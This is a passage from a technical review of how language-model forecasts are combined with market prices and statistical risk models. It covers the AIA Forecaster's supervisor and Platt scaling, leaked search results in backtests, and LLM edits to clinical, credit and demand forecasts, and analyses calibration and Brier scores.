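A single weight for all events assumes that the model is equally useful at every price, which the results for mention markets contradict. MCP and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts. When the price was between 50% and 70%, MCP was right in 22 of 38 cases. At other prices it was right in only 6 of 32, including 1 of 14 when the price was above 70%. The 22 out of 38 could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the poor record at other prices. The paper's example, in which MCP raises a 45% price to 80%, falls in the range below 50%, where the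 market was right in 13 of 18 disagreements.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern with more models. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without seeing the price. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model beat the market. The table shows the results with web search.

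| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 of 10 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | 0 of 10 |

Skill is a ratio, so it exaggerates losses at extreme prices, where the market's Brier score is small. If prices were calibrated, the market's Brier score would be about 0.25 at prices near 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. Claude's score would then be better than the market's by about 0.075 near 50% and worse by about 0.03 at 95%.

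The results near 50% are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and several of the 129 forecasts can come from the same market. The models used search results filtered by date, and Alur and colleagues warn that such filters are hard to enforce reliably. A leaked outcome would help a model most when the market's probability was near 50%.

These results suggest giving the model more weight when the price is near 50% and less when it is near 0% or 100%. Near 50%, Claude was more accurate than the market, so its best weight on these questions was above one half. At extreme prices, even a small weight on the model can make the combined forecast worse. If a calibrated price is 95% and the model's forecast is 60%, MixMCP's weights give 84.5%, which is more than 10 points too low.

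Skill also varied with timing. One day after a market opened, Claude's skill was +0.167, and four of the ten models beat the price. One day before it closed, Claude's skill was −0.829, and every model did much worse than the price. Prices tend to become more extreme near the close, so the two patterns may partly be the same effect.

The best average of two models, Claude with Kimi K2.5, still had a slightly worse Brier score than the market. But giving Claude some weight in a mix with the market price would have improved on the price alone, at least on these questions, because the gap between their Brier scores was smaller than D, the mean squared difference between Claude's forecasts and the price. Claude's forecasts differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of 750 cases, so D was at least 0.016. Claude's Brier score was only 6.8% worse than the market's, so the gap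 would be 0.014 even if the market's score were as bad as 0.20, about what a constant base-rate forecast would get.

Tiwari and colleagues learned such weights from past questions. They fitted separate weights for each source of forecasts, kept them close to a common set when data were scarce, and recalibrated the result on earlier outcomes. They compared the mix with a recalibrated version of the external forecast, so that gains from recalibration alone would not be credited to the models. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, the external forecast 0.0757 and the mix 0.0732. Alur and colleagues report that mixing their system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

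The models' learned weights were lower when more people had contributed to the external forecast. The four models' combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. This relationship remained after adjusting for how extreme the forecasts were, so a popular market may deserve more trust even when its price is near 50%. The improvement from mixing was 0.0037 on the play-money market Manifold but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

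Recalibration accounted for about 0.0007 of the mix's total gain of 0.0025. This is consistent with averages needing recalibration, though the step may also have corrected errors in the original forecasts. Methods that could vary the weights from question to question were not significantly better. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had held out, the gain was 0.0023 (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0049).

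## How the AIA Forecaster revises a market price and its own ten forecasts

A formula can limit how far a language model moves a price, but it cannot check facts or find out why two forecasts disagree. The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs presented in 2025, uses language models for both tasks and applies a formula only at the end. Alur and colleagues, who built the system, tested how it revises a market price and how it revises ten of its own forecasts. They report Brier scores and do not measure calibration directly, although some of the scores set limits on the calibration error.

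### From ten agents to one probability

The system first runs ten agents on the same question. They are separate runs of one language model, by default OpenAI's o3, and do not see one another's work. Each agent decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and then gives a probability and an explanation. On ForecastBench, the agents' average forecast scored 0.1140. The average scored 0.1174 when each agent had to choose three search queries in advance, and 0.1230 without any search.

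A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as two agents using different base rates for the same kind of event. It runs its own searches to settle them, gives a new probability, and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new probability if the rating is high and otherwise keeps the simple average of the ten forecasts.

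The last step is Platt scaling with the fixed factor of √3 from the previous section. It turns 80% into 92% and 97% into 99.8%, regardless of the evidence behind the forecast.

### Revising a market price with and without news

Alur and colleagues used 76 ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to test the effect of a market price. They blocked the largest prediction-market websites, so the system received a price only if the prompt contained one.

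| Price in the prompt | Search | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.116 |
| Yes | No | 0.103 |
| Price repeated unchanged | – | 0.096 |
| No | Yes | 0.085 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's revision was 0.007 worse than the price in its prompt. It had only the question, the price and its training data, which end before July 2024, so it probably had little information that the traders lacked. Bröcker's result implies that revising a calibrated price without new information can only make it worse. With search, the model's revision was 0.021 better than the price.

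Search improved the score by 0.031 without a market price and by 0.028 with one. On these figures, the price and the news contributed mostly different information. Alur and colleagues, however, conclude that a price replaces much of the benefit of search, because adding the price closes 42% of the gap between forecasts with and without search.

If the market prices were calibrated, the loss of 0.007 is the model's calibration error plus the resolution it lost. If it lost no resolution, its probabilities would typically have been 8 points off. The gain of 0.021 would mean that search added at least that much resolution, though the forecasts could still have been overconfident.

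The harm may have come from Platt scaling rather than the model. The complete system scored 0.0753 on these questions, so the last row of the table probably includes the supervisor and Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues do not specify whether the runs without search also included them. If they did, and the model copied a calibrated price of 80%, Platt scaling would have introduced an error by moving the forecast to 92%. If they did not, the supervisor and Platt scaling may account for some of the improvement that the table appears to show from search.

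Part of the improvement may also come from the market price being out of date. Alur and colleagues describe it as the price that earlier ForecastBench models had in their prompts. That would make it the freeze value, which was recorded ten days before forecasts were due. Their agents could search for news published after that, up to the due date.

Seventy-six questions are too few to confirm either the harm or the benefit. The loss of 0.007 per question adds up to 0.53 in squared error. A single revision could add that much if the model raised a price of 20% to 75% and the event did not happen. The lead of 0.021 per question adds up to 1.6, about the size of three such errors.

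Alur and colleagues call that lead significant but publish no test of it. Superforecasters led the market by slightly more (0.0225) on the same questions, with a p-value of 0.07. By the calculation in the first section, detecting a lead of 0.02 takes about 350 questions. Detecting a loss of 0.007 would take almost 3,000, or fewer if the model stays close to the market price.

### Search results that reveal the outcome

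When a test uses past events, search can also return information from after the cutoff date, because publishers update old web pages. When Alur and colleagues asked one search service about the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of July 2024, it returned the share price from July 2025. A forecast based on such a page can look accurate and well calibrated even if the forecaster has no skill.

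The team used a language model to flag suspicious search results and checked 502 results by hand. They estimate that 1.65% of all 4,411 results leaked later information. This is probably too low, because flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample but only 5% of the full set, and the estimate does not adjust for this. In the sample, 9 of the 421 unflagged results contained a leak. At that rate, the model would have missed about 89 leaks in the full set, instead of the 26 in the estimate, and the overall rate would be about 3%.

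Removing every flagged response barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161, but this does not remove the leaks that went unflagged, and their effect is unknown. The team's test of another model, gpt-oss-120b, shows how large the effect can be. The model scored 0.1076 against the market's 0.1106 on the same questions, but 17% of its searches returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

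Forecasting events that are still open avoids the problem. In August 2025, the system forecast live markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In its synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the forecasting site Metaculus considers this the most careful study claiming that AI matches superforecasters, but does not accept the claim, which rests mainly on forecasts of past events.

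### Merging, choosing and checking ten forecasts

There is more data on how the system revises its own forecasts. Alur and colleagues compared three kinds of supervisor on 498 ForecastBench questions. The first merged the ten forecasts into a single new probability, and the second had to choose the best of the ten. The third, used in the final system, runs searches and changes the average of the ten only when it is highly confident.

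| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten forecasts, chosen at random | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Model chooses the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Model merges the forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches, high-confidence changes only | 0.1125 |

The technical report gives two scores for a random forecast, in separate tables. The model asked to choose the best forecast scored between those two scores, so it showed no clear ability to tell a good forecast from a bad one. The model that merged the forecasts did better, but worse than the simple average. The median scored almost the same as the simple average, as did an average that left out the highest and lowest forecasts.

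Alur and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models give outliers too much weight. If nine agents forecast 70% and one forecasts 20%, the average is 65%. A model that gives the outlier a third of the weight, perhaps because its argument is the most unusual, arrives at 53%. If the correct probability was 65%, forecasting 53% instead adds 0.014 to the expected Brier score.

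Ignoring outliers can also be a mistake, because an outlier may have found something the other forecasts missed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives an example from a different system. Five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four gave probabilities averaging about 64%. The fifth noticed that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and gave 28%. The site did not make the change. A supervisor that can search could have checked how the site makes its maps, but one that only reads the forecasts would have had to guess which argument was better.

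The system uses the supervisor's new probability only when the supervisor rates its confidence as high. Most disagreements probably have no clear answer online, and for those the system falls back on the average. This can work even if the supervisor's confidence is not calibrated, as long as its new probabilities are better than the average across the cases it rates as high.

The gate does not guarantee that those new probabilities are calibrated. It may also let through probabilities based on leaked outcomes, because a supervisor that finds a page revealing the outcome has good reason to be highly confident.

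The supervisor beat all ten agents on 3.8% of the questions, or about 19. An average cannot do this, because it lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. So on those questions the supervisor must have passed the gate and moved beyond every agent's forecast in the right direction. Alur and colleagues do not report how often it moved too far in the wrong direction, how often it passed the gate, or what it would have scored without the gate. The separate effects of the search and the gate are therefore unknown.

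The supervisor improves only slightly on the average. Its gain of 0.0015 per question adds up to about 0.75 over 498 questions, less than the squared error of 1 from giving 0% to a single event that happens. The two scores for a random forecast differ by more than 0.0015, although comparing the supervisor with the average should be less noisy if both use the same ten forecasts.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that an independent supervisor modelled on the AIA Forecaster's did worse than the simple average in preliminary tests on ForecastBench, but it gives no scores. That supervisor could search, and it read the agents' reasoning without their probabilities. The paper does not mention a confidence gate. Such a gate may keep a supervisor that searches from making forecasts worse, but no published test isolates its effect.

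### Hedging and the gain from Platt scaling

To show that language models hedge towards 50%, Alur and colleagues print two excerpts of o3's reasoning.

One question was whether César Cielo's world record for 50 metres freestyle, which had stood for 14 years, would last another month. o3 considered 98% but lowered it to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns", including an unexpected record at the Paris pool. If 98% was correct, this change added 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Platt scaling would then turn 97% into 99.8%, which would add 0.0003 instead.

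The other question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. o3 noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months. Its forecast started at 62% and ended at 60%. The final forecast is one point below the historical rate, so it is weak evidence of hedging. Platt scaling would raise it to 67%.

Both events happened, so higher probabilities look better in hindsight. Two examples cannot show whether events that o3 rates at 97% happen more than 97% of the time.

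The effect of Platt scaling is much better evidence. Platt scaling improved the simple average's score on the 498 questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It changes the probabilities but not which events share the same forecast, so it leaves resolution unchanged, and the whole gain of 0.0064 is a reduction in calibration error. The squared calibration error must therefore have been at least 0.0064 before the correction, which means the average was typically at least 8 percentage points off. The remaining calibration error is unknown.

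The technical report also gives 0.1076 as the complete system's score, including the supervisor. If both figures are right, the supervisor's small advantage disappeared after Platt scaling. If the first figure actually includes the supervisor, Platt scaling improved the score from 0.1125, and the minimum typical gap is 7 points instead of 8.

Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%, so lowering forecasts from 98% to 97% explains little of the problem. For forecasts that close to certainty, some other developers do the opposite of extremising and limit how extreme a forecast can be. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament set such limits, and they tended to score higher than the other winners.

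The best factor also depends on the questions. Alur and colleagues tried fitting the correction to outcomes instead of fixing it at √3. Fitting it to the same benchmark, leaving out one question at a time, gave 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, just over half the improvement that the fixed factor achieved. Isotonic regression, which allows any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order, did worse than Platt scaling in both cases.

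*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index, where higher is better, by 1.48 points when the model did not see the crowd's forecast and by 0.72 when it did. The paper suggests that the crowd's forecast reduces the need for correction. It also notes that its model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions about French temperatures. Applying the same extremising factor to both would improve calibration on the temperature questions but worsen it on the Polymarket questions.

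Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in two of its tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. By the same reasoning as before, the bots' forecasts must typically have been at least 13 points off. The bots were not necessarily too cautious, because fitted Platt scaling can move forecasts either towards or away from 50%.

### Whether post-training explains the caution

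Alur and colleagues attribute the hedging to post-training, but one of their results raises the possibility that it comes from combining forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast also scored best after extremising, with a factor of 1.72, very close to √3. Human forecasters undergo no post-training, but their median combines about eight people's forecasts per question. As the previous section explained, combining calibrated forecasts can make the result too cautious.

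Averaging probably explains only a small part of the AIA Forecaster's underconfidence, because its ten agents' forecasts were too similar. If each agent is calibrated, their average is underconfident only to the extent that they disagree. The improvement in score from averaging measures that disagreement, and it was between 0.0042 and 0.0059, depending on which score is used for a randomly chosen forecast.

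Suppose the agents' average is 80% for half of the questions and 20% for the other half. The formula for combining calibrated forecasts then gives

0.3 × underconfidence = 0.0042 to 0.0059

so events with an average forecast of 80% would happen 81% to 82% of the time. Platt scaling raises 80% to 92%. If a correction that large was right, most of the caution must already have been present in the individual agents' forecasts. Superforecasters may differ more in what they know, so combining could explain more of their caution. Extremising also helped them less, by under 0.0034, since their best score was still worse than 0.1076.

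Other evidence that individual models are cautious is limited. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared models with market prices only on events that happened, and the five models tested on KalshiBench were overconfident.

The AIA Forecaster's own forecasts for the 64 live markets, made without search, scored 0.3609, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They must typically have been at least 33 points off, and many must have been confident and wrong. If the team applied Platt scaling here, it would have made those errors larger.

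*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews studies in which post-training damaged calibration, often because the training rewarded confident answers whether or not they were correct. These studies do not suggest that post-training generally makes models hedge, but they mostly concern a model's confidence in its own answers, which may behave differently from its forecasts of outside events.

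*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared eleven models before and after post-training. It asked each model for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. A model that gives 60% for success and 50% for failure is 10 points too optimistic, because the two should add to 100%. Post-training made all five Qwen models less optimistic, by 6 to 16 points, and all four Llama models more optimistic, by 15 to 41 points.

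This test measures optimism rather than caution, and its scenarios had no real outcomes. But it shows that post-training can shift stated probabilities in opposite directions in different model families, so the caution that Alur and colleagues corrected may be specific to o3 and their mix of questions. Testing their explanation would require comparing one model's forecasts of real events before and after post-training.

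### Mixing the system's forecasts with prices on harder questions

Alur and colleagues also built a harder test, MarketLiquid, from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The system forecast each market at five points in time, giving 1,610 questions. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The team then found the weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market prices that gave the best Brier score.

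| Questions | System | Market price | Weight on system | Weight on price | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.106 |

The brackets give 95% intervals. To score the mix, the team left out each question in turn and fitted the weights on the others.

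On MarketLiquid, the mix was about 0.005 better than the price, even though the system alone was worse than the price. This gain is larger than the 0.001 for MixMCP or the 0.0025 that Tiwari and colleagues found. The intervals may be too narrow, because all five forecasts for a market share one outcome and the team does not report adjusting for this.

Alur and colleagues do not say whether the system was given the price in this test, but the weights suggest that it was not. Under the previous section's formula for the best weight, a weight of 0.33 implies that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 points. On 1,750 live markets where it definitely had no price, they typically differed by 23 points. The model behind MixMCP, which had been given the price, typically moved it by only 12 points.

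On the 76 ForecastBench questions, mixing the market price with the system's forecast gave a worse score than the forecast alone. Alur and colleagues conclude from this that the price contained no useful information that the system lacked. But the forecast's score of 0.075 matches that of the version that already had the price in its prompt, and the price had improved that score from 0.085. A fair test would mix the price with forecasts the system made without it.

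The mix's gain on MarketLiquid could come from added resolution or from correcting miscalibrated prices, as could Cassi's lead over the market. Unlike Tiwari and colleagues, Alur and colleagues did not test against a recalibrated price, so we can't tell from the gain which explanation is right. They also did not apply Platt scaling to the mix, so its forecasts may be too cautious.

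## Statistical models whose output a language model edits

The calibration of a fitted statistical model is easier to check than that of a market price, which users usually have to take on trust. An analyst can compare the model's probabilities with outcomes on cases left out of the fitting. Hospitals and lenders use such models to estimate risk from tables of measurements. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that these models predict better than prompted GPT models on clinical tables. But a language model can also read doctors' notes, so it may have reason to revise the statistical model's probabilities.

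No published study appears to have measured the calibration of a fitted risk score before and after a language model edited it. The closest studies either don't show the language model the probability or report only how well the revised numbers rank people.

### Explanations from a kidney-injury model

In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) predicted acute kidney injury with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They fitted it on 8,000 hospital admissions, then gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, the data of 300 other patients as text. The prompts varied in whether they included four solved examples and whether they included an explanation of XGBoost's prediction.

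The explanation came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. The prompt listed the five largest contributions, with their sizes and directions. The researchers recorded XGBoost's probability for each patient but do not list it among Qwen's inputs, so Qwen apparently never received it.

The language model did see much of the calculation behind XGBoost's probability. SHAP contributions for XGBoost normally add up, in log-odds, to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Half of the patients in this sample had an injury, so the average is close to 50%, or zero in log-odds. If the five contributions the language model saw add up to 1.8 and the others cancel out, XGBoost's probability is about 86%.

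| Forecaster | Accuracy | Injuries found (of 153) | False alarms (of 147) | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.3% | 103 | 3 | – | – |
| Qwen | 49.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.366 |
| Qwen, explanation | 52.0% | 11 | 2 | 0.856 | 0.336 |
| Qwen, examples | 68.3% | 70 | 12 | 0.937 | 0.254 |
| Qwen, examples and explanation | 75.3% | 96 | 17 | 0.939 | 0.202 |

The paper's other scores imply the counts of injuries and false alarms. Without examples or an explanation, Qwen answered "no injury" for all 300 patients. The explanation alone changed only 13 answers, although Qwen repeated the directions of the contributions almost perfectly. The explanation and examples together raised accuracy to 75.3%, seven percentage points below XGBoost's own accuracy.

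Qwen's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Dasula and colleagues report that with examples it gave 0.937 for every patient, but averages for groups of patients ranged from 0.934 to 0.943, so the confidence must have varied a little. The ECE of 0.254 is the difference between 0.937 and the accuracy of 0.683. The ECE fell to 0.202 with the explanation because accuracy rose while confidence stayed the same.

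The researchers then trained a separate calibrator to predict whether Qwen's answer was right. Its inputs included XGBoost's confidence, Qwen's confidence, and how much the two models agreed on which features were important. An XGBoost calibrator followed by Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.080, and a logistic regression reduced it to 0.043. But giving every patient a confidence of 0.683 would have reduced it to zero on this sample. The logistic regression was not much more informative than that constant. It scored a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 71% for the XGBoost calibrator.

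The calibrator also estimates the chance that Qwen's answer is correct, which is different from the patient's risk of injury. When Qwen had examples but no explanation, it was right in 70 of the 82 cases where it answered "injury" (85%) and in 135 of the 218 where it answered "no injury" (62%). A calibrator that assigned 68% confidence to every answer would be calibrated over all 300. Converted to a risk of injury, that confidence would give 68% for the first group and 32% for the second, but the true rates were 85% and 38%. The real calibrator varied its scores and may have avoided this error, but the paper does not report its calibration separately for the two answers.

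Qwen was less accurate than XGBoost for the patients XGBoost was least sure about, although Dasula and colleagues conclude that Qwen can add value where XGBoost is unsure. For the 35 patients with an XGBoost confidence below 0.70, Qwen with examples was right 54% of the time and XGBoost 74%. For the 160 patients between 0.70 and 0.85, Qwen was right for one more patient than XGBoost. The gap was largest for the 105 patients above 0.85, where XGBoost was right 99% of the time and Qwen 65%. Over the whole sample, Qwen alone was right for 9 patients and XGBoost alone for 51. Choosing between the models by XGBoost's confidence did not improve on using XGBoost for every patient.

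The paper gives no ECE for XGBoost, so its calibration is unknown. The balanced sample is also a problem for using the probabilities in a hospital. If 20% of real admissions involved a kidney injury, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% would have a true risk of only about 50%, because the model learned from a sample in which injuries were much more common.

### A default probability in the prompt

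The closest thing to a direct test is *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026). It trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 24,000 credit card holders to predict who would default. For 2,000 other card holders, Claude Sonnet 5 was given the forest's probability and yes-or-no decision, the eight most important features, and 12 solved examples. Claude returned its own decision and probability of default.

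Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The forest scored 0.790 and Claude's revision scored 0.782, a small but statistically significant loss. Without the forest's output, Claude scored 0.723 using the same features.

Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination because it caught more defaulters. Claude flagged about 217 of the 442 defaulters (49%) and the forest 165 (37%). But Claude also flagged about 169 clients who did not default, against 82 for the forest. Lowering the probability at which the forest flags a client would likewise catch more defaulters and raise more false alarms. Since the forest ranked clients slightly better overall, this would probably have caught as many defaulters as Claude did, with fewer false alarms.

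AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities and stays the same if every probability is halved. The study reports neither ECE nor a Brier score for the forest or for Claude, but its counts are weak evidence that Claude overstated the risk. Claude flagged about 139 more clients than the forest did, and its flagged group included about 52 more defaulters. If Claude kept most of the forest's flags, only about 37% of the clients it added defaulted. If its decisions also matched its probabilities, it gave each of those clients a default probability above 50%.

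The examples may have contributed, because half of them were defaulters, compared with 22% of the clients. A model that estimated the base rate from the examples would raise a correct default probability of 20% to about 47%. Making the same adjustment for every client would not change AUROC.

Claude had no information that the forest lacked, so by Bröcker's result from the first section, it could not have improved a calibrated forecast. A reverse test supports this: when the researchers added Claude's answers to the forest's inputs, the forest's predictions did not improve. The study cannot show what happens when the language model also reads new information, such as a loan application.

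### How strongly a supplied risk moves the answer

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the chance that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt contained the patient's current measurements and an earlier risk estimate, which the researchers set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's average answer by 26 percentage points. For about 30% of the patient records, however, at least one increase in the earlier estimate lowered the answer.

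The researchers made up these earlier estimates, so the experiment does not show how Qwen would treat a validated risk score. If Qwen would answer 50% on its own and gave a calibrated score the same weight as these estimates, it would change 10% to 37% and 90% to 63%, which would add 0.07 to the Brier score. Giving an estimate partial weight is more reasonable when it is old, since the patient's condition may have changed.

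In another test, Qwen saw its own previous estimate for the same patient. Its Brier score was 0.281 without the estimate and 0.284 with it. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so its probabilities were typically at least 18 points off even without the earlier estimate. For all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, when the earlier estimate changed the new one, it increased the error more often than it reduced it.

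Qwen also changed its estimate more in response to bad news than to good news. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. This is partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but the asymmetry remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for that. If a model revises a risk estimate many times as measurements go up and down, the estimate could therefore drift upwards. Qwen's answers averaged 9.5 points higher when the prompt included its previous estimate than when it didn't.

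### Leaving the final probability to a fitted model

Some designs use the language model to read text and leave the final probability to a statistical model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes one for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama-3.1-8B reads a note and fills in a fixed list of variables, such as temperature and white blood cell count. A program deletes impossible values, and XGBoost calculates the risk from the rest. The researchers trained XGBoost on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg, then tested the system on 202 other patients from that hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf.

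| Hospital | ECE, original | ECE, recalibrated | Brier score, original | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.118 | 0.046 |
| Düsseldorf | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

The original probabilities were poorly calibrated at both hospitals, although the system ranked patients very well at Regensburg (an AUROC of 0.982). The recalibration has the same form as Platt scaling, with constants fitted to outcomes, so all of the improvement in the Brier score comes from calibration. At Regensburg the score improved by 0.072, which implies that the original probabilities were typically off by about 27 percentage points. Bateni and Abdolali fitted and tested each correction on the same patients, so the recalibrated figures look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

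The two hospitals needed different corrections. At Regensburg the probabilities were far too high, and the fitted constants lower 90% to about 38%. At Düsseldorf they were too extreme, and the constants lower 90% to about 74%. A hospital that used the other's correction would make large errors, so recalibration needs local outcomes even if the language model reads every note perfectly.

Llama's reading errors can also affect the final probability. XGBoost raised 20 false alarms among 200 patients when it worked from the original Regensburg tables, and 28 among 202 when it worked from Llama's reading of the notes. Bateni and Abdolali do not report calibration for the version without a language model, so the share of the error that comes from reading is unknown. Real notes might be harder to read than these, which the researchers used Llama to write from the hospitals' tables. The program that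 checks the variables cannot catch a plausible mistake, such as a temperature of 38.5°C recorded as 37.5°C.

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) presents BC-LLM, a method in which the language model also helps to choose the variables. The language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the notes, such as whether the patient has a history of kidney disease, and answers them for each patient. A logistic regression learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each answer. The method repeatedly drops one question, asks the language model for replacements based on part of the data, and uses the remaining data to decide whether to accept one, so it can reject a poor suggestion and keep the existing question.

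Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to revise a hospital's existing model of readmission after heart failure. A regression combined the old model's risk prediction with the answers to four questions about patients' notes, using weights fitted to outcomes rather than chosen by the language model. The revised model was trained on 1,000 patients and tested on 500. Its AUROC was 0.64, up from 0.60, but the 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.70 includes the old value.

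The revised model's Brier score was 0.14, but the paper gives none for the old model. If about 17% of the patients were readmitted, forecasting 17% for every patient would also score 0.14. Fitting the last step to outcomes does not guarantee calibration either. A simpler method in the same test also fitted a regression to a language model's questions and scored 0.29. Its probabilities must typically have been at least 20 points off.

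A sepsis warning system in San Diego, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model only when a statistical model's risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Higher scores trigger an alarm automatically. Within that range, the language model searches the notes for symptoms of sepsis and of similar illnesses, and an alarm goes off only if the symptoms support sepsis and a bacterial infection. In the test on past patients, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 23% to 53%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at about 72%.

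The language model in this system changes the alarm but not the probability, so a patient with a score of 0.7 keeps that score whether or not the notes support sepsis.

### Sales and demand forecasts

People have edited statistical forecasts for much longer than language models have. Supply-chain companies commonly produce a computer forecast of demand, which planners then adjust for exceptional circumstances. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments also went in the wrong direction more often, which suggests a bias towards optimism. They developed models to remove such biases. Someone checking a language model's edits could also score upward and downward edits separately, especially given Qwen's stronger reaction to bad news.

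*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com that restricts how a language model can edit forecasts. A statistical model called TimesFM forecasts daily ticket sales, and the system keeps a copy of its forecast that the language model cannot change. The language model can multiply, add to or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days. It must record its evidence and a confidence level for each edit, and the software rejects edits to past data or to dates outside the forecast.

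For New Year 2026, for example, the system looked up the previous year and found sales of 808 on the holiday and 1,337 on the next working day (in rescaled units), so it multiplied the holiday baseline by 0.60. Over 126 days on one air route, such edits greatly reduced the error in all four holiday periods. During the Spring Festival, the average error fell from 743 to 89. On the other 106 days, the published averages imply an error of about 204 before editing and 205 after, so the language model seems to have left the baseline alone when there was no holiday to adjust for.

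These are point forecasts. A forecast of 600 tickets includes no probability, so it can be accurate but not calibrated in the sense used here. The confidence levels do not supply that probability, because they follow a rule in the prompt: 0.9 for two strong pieces of evidence that agree, 0.7 for one, and less for weaker support. Liao and colleagues do not check whether edits with a confidence of 0.9 succeed more often than those with 0.7.

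In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) had language models edit statistical forecasts that express uncertainty as a set of samples, each showing how a quantity such as traffic or energy use might develop. The language model read relevant text, such as notice of a planned closure, and corrected each sample. The researchers scored the forecasts with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical quantities and is better when lower.

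| Forecaster | Correcting Lag-Llama | Correcting Chronos | Forecasting without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.382 | 0.492 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.162 | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.494 | 0.644 | 0.592 |

Lag-Llama and Chronos are statistical models that forecast from past numbers alone. The large language models improved their forecasts greatly, while the smallest made them worse. The test favours editing, because Ashok and colleagues used only tasks that a forecaster cannot do well without the accompanying text. Gemini and Claude did about as well without any statistical forecast, so most of their improvement came from the text. Ashok and colleagues describe a lower score as better calibration, but the score, like the Brier score, also rewards resolution, and the large gains probably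 come more from the added information than from better calibration.

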